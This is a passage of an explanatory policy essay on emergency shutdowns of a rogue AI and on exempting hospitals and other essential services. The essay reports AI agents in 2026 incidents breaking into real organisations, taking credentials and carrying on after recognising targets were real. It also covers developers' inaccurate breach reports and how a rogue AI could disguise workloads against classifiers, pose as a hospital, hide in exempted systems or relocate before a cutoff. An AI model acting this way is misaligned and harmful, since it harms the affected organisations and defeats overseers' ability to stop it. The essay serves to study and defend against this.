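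Correcting a mistake could take a week, during which the order stays in force. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary then has five days to answer, after which silence counts as a refusal. Under the bill, only the company can petition, so a hospital that had lost a model it needed would have to persuade the company to do so. The penalties also encourage companies to cut off too much, because a company that defies an order could pay up to $20 million a day, while the bill sets no penalty for shutting off more than the order requires. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone, which shows how a company may respond when it can't separate its users in time.

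The bill would also fail to cover some of the AIs that people worry about most. In the scenario from Colgan and colleagues, the developer has no operational control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on, so an order to the developer wouldn't stop the agent. The firm running the agent may well earn too little for the bill to apply. Authorities would then have to act on the data centre, which could also be running the hospital's database. The bill gives them no power to cut off computing there and has no rule for which services to spare.

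The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped the committee would hold a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

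### California's veto and Britain's data centres

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". When ordering one, they would have had to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. That is a more useful time to consider the risk than when rules are written, months or years before any emergency, as in the federal bill. However, SB 1047 left the judgement to the developer, who might know little about which hospitals used its model.

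SB 1047 also covered operators of large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing to train one of these models, the cluster's operator would have had to know who the customer was and be able to shut down the resources running the customer's models. That is a cutoff by operator, and it would have left other customers' work running. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53, the California AI safety law he signed in September 2025, has no shutdown requirement.

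A British proposal comes closest to compute denial as a whole. The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would allow regulations empowering a minister to order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had contributed to a security or operational failure posing a catastrophic risk.

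Sobel's amendment has no exemption for essential services. It counts large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services as a catastrophic risk, but closing a large data centre might cause the same disruption. It covers AI systems available either to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services, so a hospital's reliance on a system can help bring that system within the minister's power. The minister could choose to stop only the AI system and leave the data centre's other tenants running. The regulations could also add exemptions, but the amendment doesn't require them.

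Under the amendment, a wrongly closed data centre would be slow to reopen, because it would first have to complete incident reports and take steps to prevent a recurrence. Those steps make much less sense for a site that never housed a rogue AI. If officials enforced an order themselves, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation. The American bill offers no compensation. Sobel's amendment also calls for regular emergency exercises, which could be its most valuable part for hospitals if operators used them to find out what else stops when a site is shut down.

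Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The Commons had not considered it by June 3, 2026. After the bill moved to the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, including the power to shut down data centres, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government resisted, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", as quoted by Mondaq. This argument against a general shutdown would have less force against a power with workable exemptions.

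On October 19 the government tabled its own amendment, which aims to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith's critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. The bill had reached its report stage in the Lords, one of its last stages, when Mondaq published *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

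None of these proposals would exempt software by checking what it is. The closest American idea is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on September 9. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, for guidelines on tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and deciding whether their actions fall within accepted uses. A week later, its sponsors had not yet formally introduced it, according to WLRN. Such guidelines might help a cloud provider recognise a legitimate agent, but the provider could not use them to identify a hospital's database.

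## Imitation: a rogue workload that claims to be a protected one

A person or an AI can disguise a rogue workload by falsely telling the cloud provider that it belongs to a hospital. The workload can also look like hospital computing from outside, for instance in how much power it draws and when it is busy.

The checks a provider must make depend on the kind of exemption. If it exempts operators, such as hospitals, it has to confirm that the hospital holds the account and that whoever is asking speaks for the hospital. If it stops only suspicious workloads, or wants a further check on those it has spared, it has to look at what the workloads are doing. If it exempts specific workloads, it relies mainly on cryptographic proof of which software is running.

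Impersonation is probably most dangerous in the first hours of a cutoff. Hospitals that were cut off by mistake will be calling to get their records back, and the provider's staff will be under pressure to believe every caller. A capable AI could pose as one of these hospitals in convincing emails or phone calls. Staff can protect themselves by calling back on a number that the hospital registered before the emergency, and by refusing to exempt machines that nobody registered. These checks will also block some real hospitals, such as one that moved its records to a new account the week before.

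### What a cloud provider can see

A provider can learn a fair amount about a workload from outside measurements, without reading the customer's data. Using these measurements to sort workloads into categories is called workload classification. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assessed what providers could observe, partly through interviews with six of them. It focused on whether providers could help governments detect large training runs, so applying its findings to a hospital database, as this table does, is an inference.

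| What the provider can observe | What it might reveal about a supposed records database | How easily a customer can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, billing addresses, payment details, login locations | Whether the account matches a registered hospital | Often possible |
| Type and number of machines rented, and for how long | Whether the customer has rented far more than a database needs | Very hard or impossible |
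| Power use, and traffic between machines | Whether many machines are working on one job | Sometimes possible, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Whether the chip is doing AI work | Sometimes possible, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | What the software does | Providers do not normally look |

The hardware a customer rents is the most reliable evidence of what the customer is running, because nobody can use a hundred accelerators without the provider knowing. A records database needs no accelerators, so the provider can leave them out of a database's exemption without needing a classifier.

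A provider can often infer from the other measurements whether a workload involves AI, whether it is training or running a model, and roughly how much computing it uses. It can't tell which model is running. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that providers could not cut off a particular model without looking at customers' code or data. Even if investigators knew which model had gone rogue, they could not find its copies from power readings. Providers open customers' data when the law compels them to, so officials could order inspections of a few suspicious workloads, but they could hardly order one for every protected workload.

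Early classifiers were about 95 per cent accurate at telling AI workloads apart. Heim and colleagues doubted that the classifiers would be as accurate in a working data centre, because their developers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In a cutoff, a mistake could switch off that customer's machines.

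### Classifiers against disguise

Experiments in 2026 did somewhat better and also tested disguises. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia accelerators already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, its classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training.

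Those readings pass through software, which an intruder might be able to alter. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of one accelerator. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in their classifier's training data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead measured power at the electricity meter of a whole data centre, though only in simulation. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

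Disguises lowered these figures, sometimes by a lot. Rahman and Tajdari let an evader study one version of their classifier and then retrained it. The retrained classifier caught every disguise it had trained on, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest disguises it had not trained on. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, testing their classifier on each after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth until they added a rule aimed at it. In the simulated data centre, the best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but Kimpson and colleagues still caught 87 per cent of the runs that used it by watching for a day.

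The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari explain why such a slowdown is hard to avoid. Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, and the extra computation uses a measurable amount of energy.

A rogue AI sheltering in spared capacity would probably be running a model rather than training one. A hospital that uses AI to read brain scans is also running a model, so even a perfect detector of training would flag neither.

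The method of Gargiulo and Kulp is more useful here because it separates AI from other work. It might catch a model running on an accelerator that a hospital had registered for non-AI work, such as conventional image processing. But none of these experiments tested whether a hospital's inference can be told apart from anyone else's. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system, WAVE, that distinguishes between kinds of inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but it adds at least 1,200 per cent to the running time. A scan that normally takes ten seconds to analyse would take more than two minutes. A provider might use WAVE for occasional spot checks, but a stroke unit couldn't work with it running all day.

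These studies also measured accelerators, while most protected workloads probably run on ordinary processors. In a cutoff, a classifier would have to tell whether a workload really does the protected job it is supposed to do, and nobody appears to have tested one on that task.

### A thousand false alarms for ten rogue workloads

Even a very accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms, because rogue workloads would be rare. Suppose 100,000 protected workloads are still running after a cutoff, along with 10 rogue ones that are passing as protected. The classifier detects 99 per cent of rogue workloads and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. It will flag about 10 rogue workloads and 1,000 honest ones. The share of flagged workloads that are actually rogue is

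(10 × 0.99) ÷ (10 × 0.99 + 100,000 × 0.01) = 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9,

or about 1 per cent. With the 3 per cent false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, there would be about 3,000 honest workloads on the list instead of 1,000. For even half of the flagged workloads to be rogue, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

The classifier is still useful because it cuts the number of suspects from 100,010 to about 1,010. If each takes half an hour to check, 50 investigators could get through the shorter list in about ten hours, while the full list would take them six weeks of working around the clock. But ten hours may be too long to leave a rogue AI running. The alternative is to stop everything on the shorter list at once, which might include an intensive care unit's monitors.

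A second test would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. If it were as accurate as the first, only about 10 honest workloads would still be flagged alongside the 10 rogue ones. But the errors would often be related. A hospital that analyses a large batch of scans every night may look odd both on a power meter and in its network traffic. Kimpson and colleagues warn that honest batch jobs can have a rhythm similar to training, and such a job could set off the detector repeatedly.

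Watching for longer also reduces false alarms. The day-long test in the simulated data centre had a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent, which would wrongly flag 100 honest workloads in the example instead of 1,000. After one hour, though, the test had caught only 44 per cent of the best-disguised training runs.

The example also assumes that the classifier detects 99 per cent of rogue workloads even when they try to evade it. If detection fell to 43 per cent, the worst result against the hardest disguises in the experiments, nearly six of the ten rogue workloads would escape. If one escaped, the others might too, since copies of one AI would probably use the same disguise.

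Providers should also compare accounts with one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a cloud provider's many customers may all be working for one actor, who could split a job among them. Each account might then look small and ordinary.

### Few, registered and dull

Imitation is hardest when there are few protected workloads, their owners have registered them in advance, and they behave predictably. With 300 protected workloads, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces three false alarms, which one person could check in an afternoon.

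Registration lets officials check identities before the emergency, when they have time to visit the hospital and ask what each system does. Any new claim made after that stands out. A rogue AI would have to take over a registered machine, which is intrusion, or have got a false entry onto the register earlier. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the detailed checks that banks make on risky customers, and they think this is practical partly because few customers rent enough computing to train a leading model. There are many more hospitals than such customers, so checking them all to the same standard would cost much more.

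A workload with a regular routine is easier to check because the provider can compare its current behaviour with its past behaviour. A hospital's records database, for example, answers similar requests from the same wards every day and sends little data anywhere else. If it suddenly started sending large files abroad, the provider could notice the change without knowing what hospital computing looks like in general, and somebody could investigate. But the cutoff itself will disturb these patterns as hospitals switch to backup systems and thousands of staff log in again at once, so the comparison may be least reliable in the first few hours.

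A general AI assistant is much easier to imitate. Hospital staff might use one to summarise notes, write letters, search the web and fix software. It runs on accelerators, its workload rises and falls unpredictably, and it may act through other programs. A rogue AI might do most of the same things, so if the exemption covers any AI that a hospital uses, it would hardly need to disguise its workload. AI for cyber defence is even harder to distinguish from a rogue AI, because a defender's model and an attacker's would both search networks for weaknesses. The organisations that first regained access to Mythos 5 in June were using it for this kind of defensive work.

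### The Red Cross's digital emblem

Hospitals display a red cross in war so that armies will spare them, but their computers have no equivalent. Since 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been developing a digital emblem to mark the systems of hospitals and humanitarian organisations as protected under the law of armed conflict (ICRC, *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*). Like an exemption from a cutoff, the emblem only works if people with the power to shut a system down trust it.

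The ICRC's *Towards a ‘digital emblem’* (2022) describes three designs. One would attach a label to a hospital's domain name, and another would build the emblem into its IP addresses. The third, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), uses chains of signed certificates. The ICRC chose to focus on ADEM after nearly four years of consultations.

In the draft *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), a hospital publishes an emblem, a signed statement that lists its protected addresses and when the protection starts and ends. A government or another authority separately signs an endorsement of the hospital's public key, a published code that others use to check the hospital's signatures. The endorsement can limit which addresses the hospital may mark and how long each emblem lasts. Anyone checking the emblem verifies the signatures and dates, then decides whether to trust the authority. An impostor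 could copy a picture of a red cross, but it would have to steal a secret signing key or deceive an authority to produce an emblem with a trusted endorsement.

This would make false claims of identity harder, but it wouldn't reveal what a machine is doing. In Linker's draft, an emblem covers every program that can be reached at the marked address. Organisations may mark only systems used solely for protected purposes, but the emblem can't prove that they have obeyed this rule. It would also cover a rogue AI running at a marked address.

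Armed forces are supposed to check for the emblem before they attack. In *Digital Emblems*, Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) reason that attackers will pay attention to it only if they are confident that targets "cannot fake protection" and that checking won't reveal a planned attack. A cutoff would need similar secrecy. If officials queried thousands of hospital servers an hour beforehand, a rogue AI with access to one of them might work out that a cutoff was coming. Officials could avoid this by keeping their own copy of the exemption list.

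Fainchtein and colleagues also discuss diplomatic bags, which customs officers may not open. Smugglers have put diplomatic markings on drug shipments to avoid inspection. An exemption from a cutoff should therefore protect a workload from being switched off but still let officials inspect it.

Even a genuine mark can help attackers. When the ICRC published its proposals in 2022, SecurityWeek reported concerns that the emblem could help attackers find "soft targets" and that malicious actors would falsely claim protection. In a cutoff, a rogue AI could use a public list of marked addresses to find the machines that would stay on.

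The emblem won't be ready for a cutoff soon. The project's second phase began in Geneva on July 9, 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026), and SecurityBrief Asia describes a move from developing the concept to testing and standards. But by that month the relevant working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, had adopted only a list of requirements, according to the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*. ADEM was still an individual proposal. An earlier draft of the requirements by Fainchtein and colleagues suggests that digital emblems could also mark civilian infrastructure, such as an electrical substation that serves a hospital. That would bring them closer to covering the services a cutoff would need to spare.

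### Whom the law can deter

The red cross is also protected by law. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits improper use of the emblem. It also prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning protected status (perfidy). These rules apply in armed conflict, and a rogue AI emergency might not count as one. The 1949 Geneva Conventions restrict use of the physical emblem in peacetime too, but Swissinfo reports that humanitarian law would still have to define a digital one. A government planning a cutoff would probably need to make it an offence to falsely claim an exemption.

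Such an offence could deter people. A company director who passed off ordinary servers as a hospital's would risk a fine or prison. An army that falsely claimed protected status would risk prosecution, and its enemy might stop respecting its real hospitals.

A rogue AI has much less to lose from a false claim. A court can't imprison it, and a fine would fall on its developer or operator, who has already lost control of it. The worst the authorities can do to the AI is shut it down, which they are already trying to do. A false claim could therefore save it, and would leave it little worse off if it failed. Its training might still make it reluctant to break the law or impersonate a hospital, but relying on this would be unwise when the system is already acting against its operators' intentions.

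A rogue AI may need someone to open an account for it, sign a registration form or vouch for a machine, and the law could still make imitation harder by influencing those people. If cloud providers faced a penalty for approving an exemption without checking it, they would have a stronger reason to call the hospital back to confirm the request. The penalty would have to be moderate, or providers would protect themselves by turning away real hospitals.

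## Intrusion: a rogue AI inside a genuinely protected system

A rogue AI that has already broken into a hospital's systems doesn't need to impersonate a hospital. If the cloud provider calls the hospital's registered number, a real employee will ask for the records system to stay on. The provider is right to accept the request because the site, operator and account are all genuine, but the AI also benefits from the exemption.

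Identity checks can't prevent this because they establish who is responsible for a machine, not who else is using it. If the AI has a nurse's login, the records system will treat it as the nurse.

### Where the AI's model is running

Whether exempting the hospital also protects the AI depends on where the model runs. Suppose it runs on rented machines in another city and uses a stolen login to control the hospital's records system. If the cutoff shuts down the rented machines, the AI loses control of the records system even though the hospital stays on. The AI may leave behind an extra account, or a small program that keeps doing what it was set to do, but it can no longer control either.

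The AI could instead have put a copy of its weights on the hospital's own machines, and then the exemption would keep the AI itself running. This is harder, because the AI has to move a very large file there unnoticed and find hardware that can run it.

Or the hospital may already use the model that has gone rogue, inside an assistant it bought from a software company. In that case the rogue AI doesn't need to break in, and exempting the assistant exempts it too.

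| | The AI steers hospital systems from outside | The AI runs on the hospital's machines | The hospital's assistant uses the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it got there | A stolen login or another way in | It copied its weights there | The hospital bought it |
| If officials cut off everything except the hospital | The AI stops, provided the cutoff reaches its machines | The AI keeps running | The assistant keeps running if officials also spare the machines that serve it |
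| What staff must do at the hospital | Close the AI's accounts and remove what it left | Find the copy and stop it | Stop the assistant or give it another model |

The cutoff may not reach the AI's machines if they are abroad. Officials could then leave the hospital's computers on but disconnect them from outside networks. A hospital that keeps its records in the building could probably work that way for a while. One that keeps them in the cloud would need at least its cloud connection, which the AI might also be able to use.

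Intrusion into a cloud provider would be worse than intrusion into a hospital, because the management software that must stay on for the hospital is also what the provider would use to switch off its other customers. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI might compromise the systems that would carry out a shutdown order.

### Agents that entered real organisations in 2026

AI agents got into the systems of several real organisations in 2026, all during training or testing. On June 19, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It gained non-public access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model retrieved internal files and credentials and wrote its own files, according to the company statement relayed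 in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. The company apologised for the access and for how it had handled its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The Hugging Face breach in July went further. OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models on its site, though the company was still assessing the damage.

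OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model had entered the real systems of one of three organisations. The models' instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. In four runs, Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published code that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into the systems of a security company it had not set out to attack. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

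The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

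All these agents seem to have operated other people's systems from outside. None of the accounts describes a model running its own weights on a victim's machines, and Anthropic rules this out for Claude. When the testers noticed, they could stop the agents by stopping the tests, which took AISI about an hour. Cutting off the AI's own computing therefore worked, but the conditions were easy because the testers controlled the machines and the agents were working on set tasks, not preparing to survive a cutoff.

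The incidents are also only weak evidence that an agent can hide in a victim's systems for long. Services Australia didn't know about the Medicare breach for 12 weeks, but the intruder may have been gone after the first morning. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of ongoing access, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

However, an agent's access can outlast efforts to remove it. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt an internal service that agents had misused. By July 8, the day OpenAI recorded the rebuild as complete, the agents had regained internet access through it. In AISI's tests, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. If even one copy of a rogue AI were still running somewhere, it might get back into a hospital's systems after staff thought they had removed it.

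### When the hospital's own assistant is the suspect

Suppose a hospital group uses an assistant, built on a large developer's model, to summarise patients' notes, draft letters and list current medicines. Copies of the same model have gone rogue in a distant cloud region, and officials want to stop the model everywhere. The hospital group asks them to exempt its assistant.

The assistant probably doesn't qualify for an exemption in a short cutoff. As long as the records database stays on, doctors can read the notes and write the letters themselves, though more slowly. Essential services could do without some of their other AI even more easily. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* mentions finding themes in survey comments and checking uploaded documents for missing pages, which a clerk could do. A hospital would have a stronger claim if it no longer had clerks to do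 such work.

If officials spared the assistant, they would probably have to spare machines outside the hospital too, because the hospital's software typically sends text to a model in a data centre and gets an answer back. The developer could reserve a few machines there for hospitals and shut down the rest, but each reserved machine, or group of machines working together, would hold the complete model, because nobody can separate out the part that summarises notes.

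How dangerous the hospital's copy would be depends partly on why the other copies went rogue. If somebody altered them, as the firm does in the scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a hospital using the original model might not be at risk. But the copies may have gone rogue because of their circumstances, such as their instructions or the messages they received. OpenAI found that agents in the Hugging Face incident took on goals from one another. A hospital's copy might be unaffected if no rogue agent could send it messages, but a copy that reads referral letters and emails from outsiders could still receive them.

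The fault could also come from the model's original training, in which case the hospital's copy has it too. That copy's good behaviour so far would be only mildly reassuring, because summarising notes may never have put it in a situation like the one in which the others went wrong.

Officials would have to choose before they knew the cause. OpenAI published its full explanation of the Hugging Face breach on August 26, more than five weeks after tracing it to its own agents. It attributed the breach to a combination of causes, including training that had rewarded cheating and tasks that may have had no solution.

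The risk also depends on the assistant's access. A rogue copy that can only read notes and show text to a doctor can still do harm by leaving a drug off a list, but it has few ways to help copies elsewhere. If the hospital also lets it send email, run programs and change records, it already has most of the access an intruder would want.

Once officials suspect the model itself, the safer course is to keep the hospital's records system running and stop the AI assistant, or switch it to an unrelated model, since an older version of the same model might share the fault. A developer could argue that its ordinary safeguards make the hospital's copy safe. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what its test models did. That is a fair point about the 2026 incidents, nearly all of which involved models with reduced safeguards, but a suspect model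 may have learned to get round the ordinary safeguards too.

### How well the likely exempt sectors protect themselves

Hospitals and public agencies would be high on any exemption list, and many are hard to secure. They run old equipment that they can't easily take offline to update, and thousands of staff and dozens of suppliers need to log in.

Official figures give a rough picture. According to the Australian National Audit Office, the Australian Government ranked third among sectors for notifiable data breaches in 2023–24. The privacy regulator received 1,113 breach notifications from business and government in 2024, up about 25 per cent from 893 in 2023. Health providers have usually reported more breaches than any other sector since notification became compulsory in 2018.

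Such rankings partly reflect how much personal information a sector holds and how conscientiously it reports. They also count mistakes, such as emails sent to the wrong person. They are almost no use for assessing power grids, because an intruder could control a substation without touching anyone's personal data.

In June 2024, criminals attacked the computer systems of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. According to NHS England, the two worst-affected hospital trusts had to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. An exemption list would have to include suppliers like Synnovis, so their security would matter as much as the hospitals'.

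The Medicare breach showed how slowly even a large agency can react. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12 but waited until September 10 to email Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Agency staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and took until September 15 to confirm the weakness, Information Age reports. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, which few hospitals can afford. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

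Hospitals and agencies aren't uniquely weak, though. One of the organisations that Claude entered was a security company, and by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. But an exemption makes hospitals more attractive targets. A hospital login is more useful to an AI that expects a cutoff than a login to an online shop of the same size, because the hospital's computers will still be running afterwards.

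### Are power grids and payment systems better isolated?

Supporters of exemptions can reply that the most critical systems are much better protected than those of a typical hospital. Grid operators usually keep the network that controls switches and generators separate from their office computers. Banks tightly restrict access to the systems that settle payments between them. An AI operating from outside needs a way in, so this isolation should help a great deal.

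The Medicare breach gives this reply a little support. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), officials said the statistics portal was separate from the systems that handle individual claims. The model doesn't appear to have reached the claims systems. But it was looking for statistics, and none of the accounts mentions an attempt to enter those systems, so the separation may never have been tested.

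Other incidents in 2026 give reason to doubt that systems believed to be isolated really are. OpenAI's agents got round controls designed to keep them off the internet. Anthropic and its testing partner believed that their test systems had no internet access, and learned otherwise only when they reviewed the records. A grid control room may be much more carefully built than a test system. But the specialists responsible for these systems knew they were testing a capable AI, and they were still wrong about the isolation. An operator's belief that a network is isolated should count for little until somebody has tested it.

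People have also broken into such systems without AI. In December 2015, intruders reached the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. In 2016, thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending payment orders through the bank's own connection to SWIFT, the network banks use to instruct one another. SWIFT's central systems were working properly and accepted the orders because they came from a genuine member, just as a records system would accept an AI using a nurse's login.

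Isolation could also weaken during the cutoff. If engineers can't log in as usual because the identity service is down, they may set up a temporary connection. Operators could find out in advance how likely this is by disconnecting the control network from everything else for a day and seeing what stops working. A network that keeps working through this test is an unusually good candidate for an exemption, because it can stay on with its outside connections cut and officials don't need to spare a cloud region for it.

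### What a hospital's assurance is worth

Before exempting a hospital, officials would ask whether it had seen any sign of the AI. In the scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a compromised hospital could honestly answer no because it hadn't noticed the extra logins. The firm running the agent, misled by the agent's false logs, would also tell officials in good faith that the agent was behaving properly. Nobody has a complete inventory of the agent's access, so officials couldn't work out which hospitals to doubt.

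Most of the victims in 2026 didn't know they had an intruder. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but Services Australia didn't, and neither did the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July. Four cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, and they leave out any organisation that noticed an agent and didn't disclose it.

If the figure is right, officials might learn little from an organisation's assurance that it is clean. Suppose a rogue AI has got into 40 of 1,000 protected organisations, and one victim in four notices. Ten organisations report an intruder, and the other 990 say they are clean, but 30 of those are wrong. An organisation's assurance therefore lowers the chance that it has an intruder only from 4 per cent to about 3 per cent.

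The AI's own developer can be mistaken too. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen agents reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the response in early July didn't understand what that meant. In its first email to Services Australia, in September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but later that month it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. OpenAI could review its own model's activity, whereas a hospital would normally have only its own logs.

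Logs held by somebody else are better evidence, especially if the AI had no access to them. A telecoms carrier, for example, can tell how much data left a hospital last night even if an intruder has altered the hospital's logs. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of the known intrusions by searching records of what their own models had done, which they had because the models were running under their control. If a rogue AI ran on machines its developer didn't control, the developer would probably have no such records.

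Searching them also takes a lot of computing power. In October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 accelerators to help its AI models review around 50 petabytes of data for incidents like the Medicare breach, according to Information Age. A general accelerator cutoff would stop such a search, but exempting the search would leave thousands of accelerators running the developer's own models.

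## Relocation: moving into spared capacity, and what could run there

If officials let a developer keep its accelerators on to search for intrusions, a rogue AI could try to move onto the developer's machines. It would need a way in, enough time to move, and hardware that can store or run its model. A stolen login or a false registration could get it in. Officials have more influence over the time and the hardware than over access.

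How much a rogue AI has to move depends on how it runs. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, a much smaller program that gives the model its instructions and carries out the actions it chooses. A leading model's weights can fill a terabyte, while a harness with its notes and passwords might fit in a few megabytes. If officials spare an AI service for hospitals, an agent could move only its harness to a spared server and use that service's model, as long as the service accepts its requests.

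An agent can bring its own model only if it first gets the weights. Agents that use Claude or GPT over the internet can't reach those models' weights, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out. The agent in the scenario from Colgan and colleagues could get its weights more easily, because they are on machines its operator rents.

### Stored copies and running copies

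A rogue AI is operating if its model is running and can act, and only persisting if a copy of its weights is on a disk but nothing is running it. Persisting takes very little hardware. A portable drive can hold a terabyte, and a hospital's archive of scans is probably many times larger.

Switching a machine off doesn't erase its disks, so a stored copy of the AI can survive in a shut-down data centre as well as in a spared one. The exemption matters because a copy on a spared machine could start running during the cutoff.

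Gruetzemacher's plan allows stored copies to remain at first, but the authorities have to neutralise the AI before they restore what they shut down. Otherwise, he argues, restoring service "resets the clock" to where things stood before the shutdown. The AI may not need a dormant copy programmed to restart it, because Gruetzemacher expects agents disabled by a shutdown to start again by default when their machines come back on.

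Recovery can begin while the AI is only contained, but he expects it to be harder and less likely to succeed. His surest remedy is to leave some measures in place indefinitely, for instance by restoring power but not networks, or to replace the network and computing equipment. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had been close to existential.

He also suggests machines should restart in a "safe mode" until somebody confirms the threat is gone. A spared machine would miss this check because it never shuts down. Somebody would have to check the hospital's records servers while doctors were using them, or move the records to clean machines first.

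### Two hours or ten days

Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable AI has escaped control but hasn't yet set up copies elsewhere. A cutoff during that period might stop it completely. Any warning gives the AI a better chance to relocate before the cutoff.

A published list of exemptions gives a rogue AI the earliest warning, possibly years ahead. The AI could move to a listed site and wait, without knowing when a cutoff was coming. A list of categories, such as hospitals with emergency departments, reveals less than a list of addresses, but a capable AI could work out many of the addresses.

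Closing cloud regions one at a time could also give a rogue AI warning. Officials could find out which hospitals depended on the first region before they closed the second, but an AI in the second region might notice the first closure and move elsewhere.

Slow authorisation has no such benefit. Getting a court order to disconnect a data centre could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't outrun a shutdown order this way, but acknowledge that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device.

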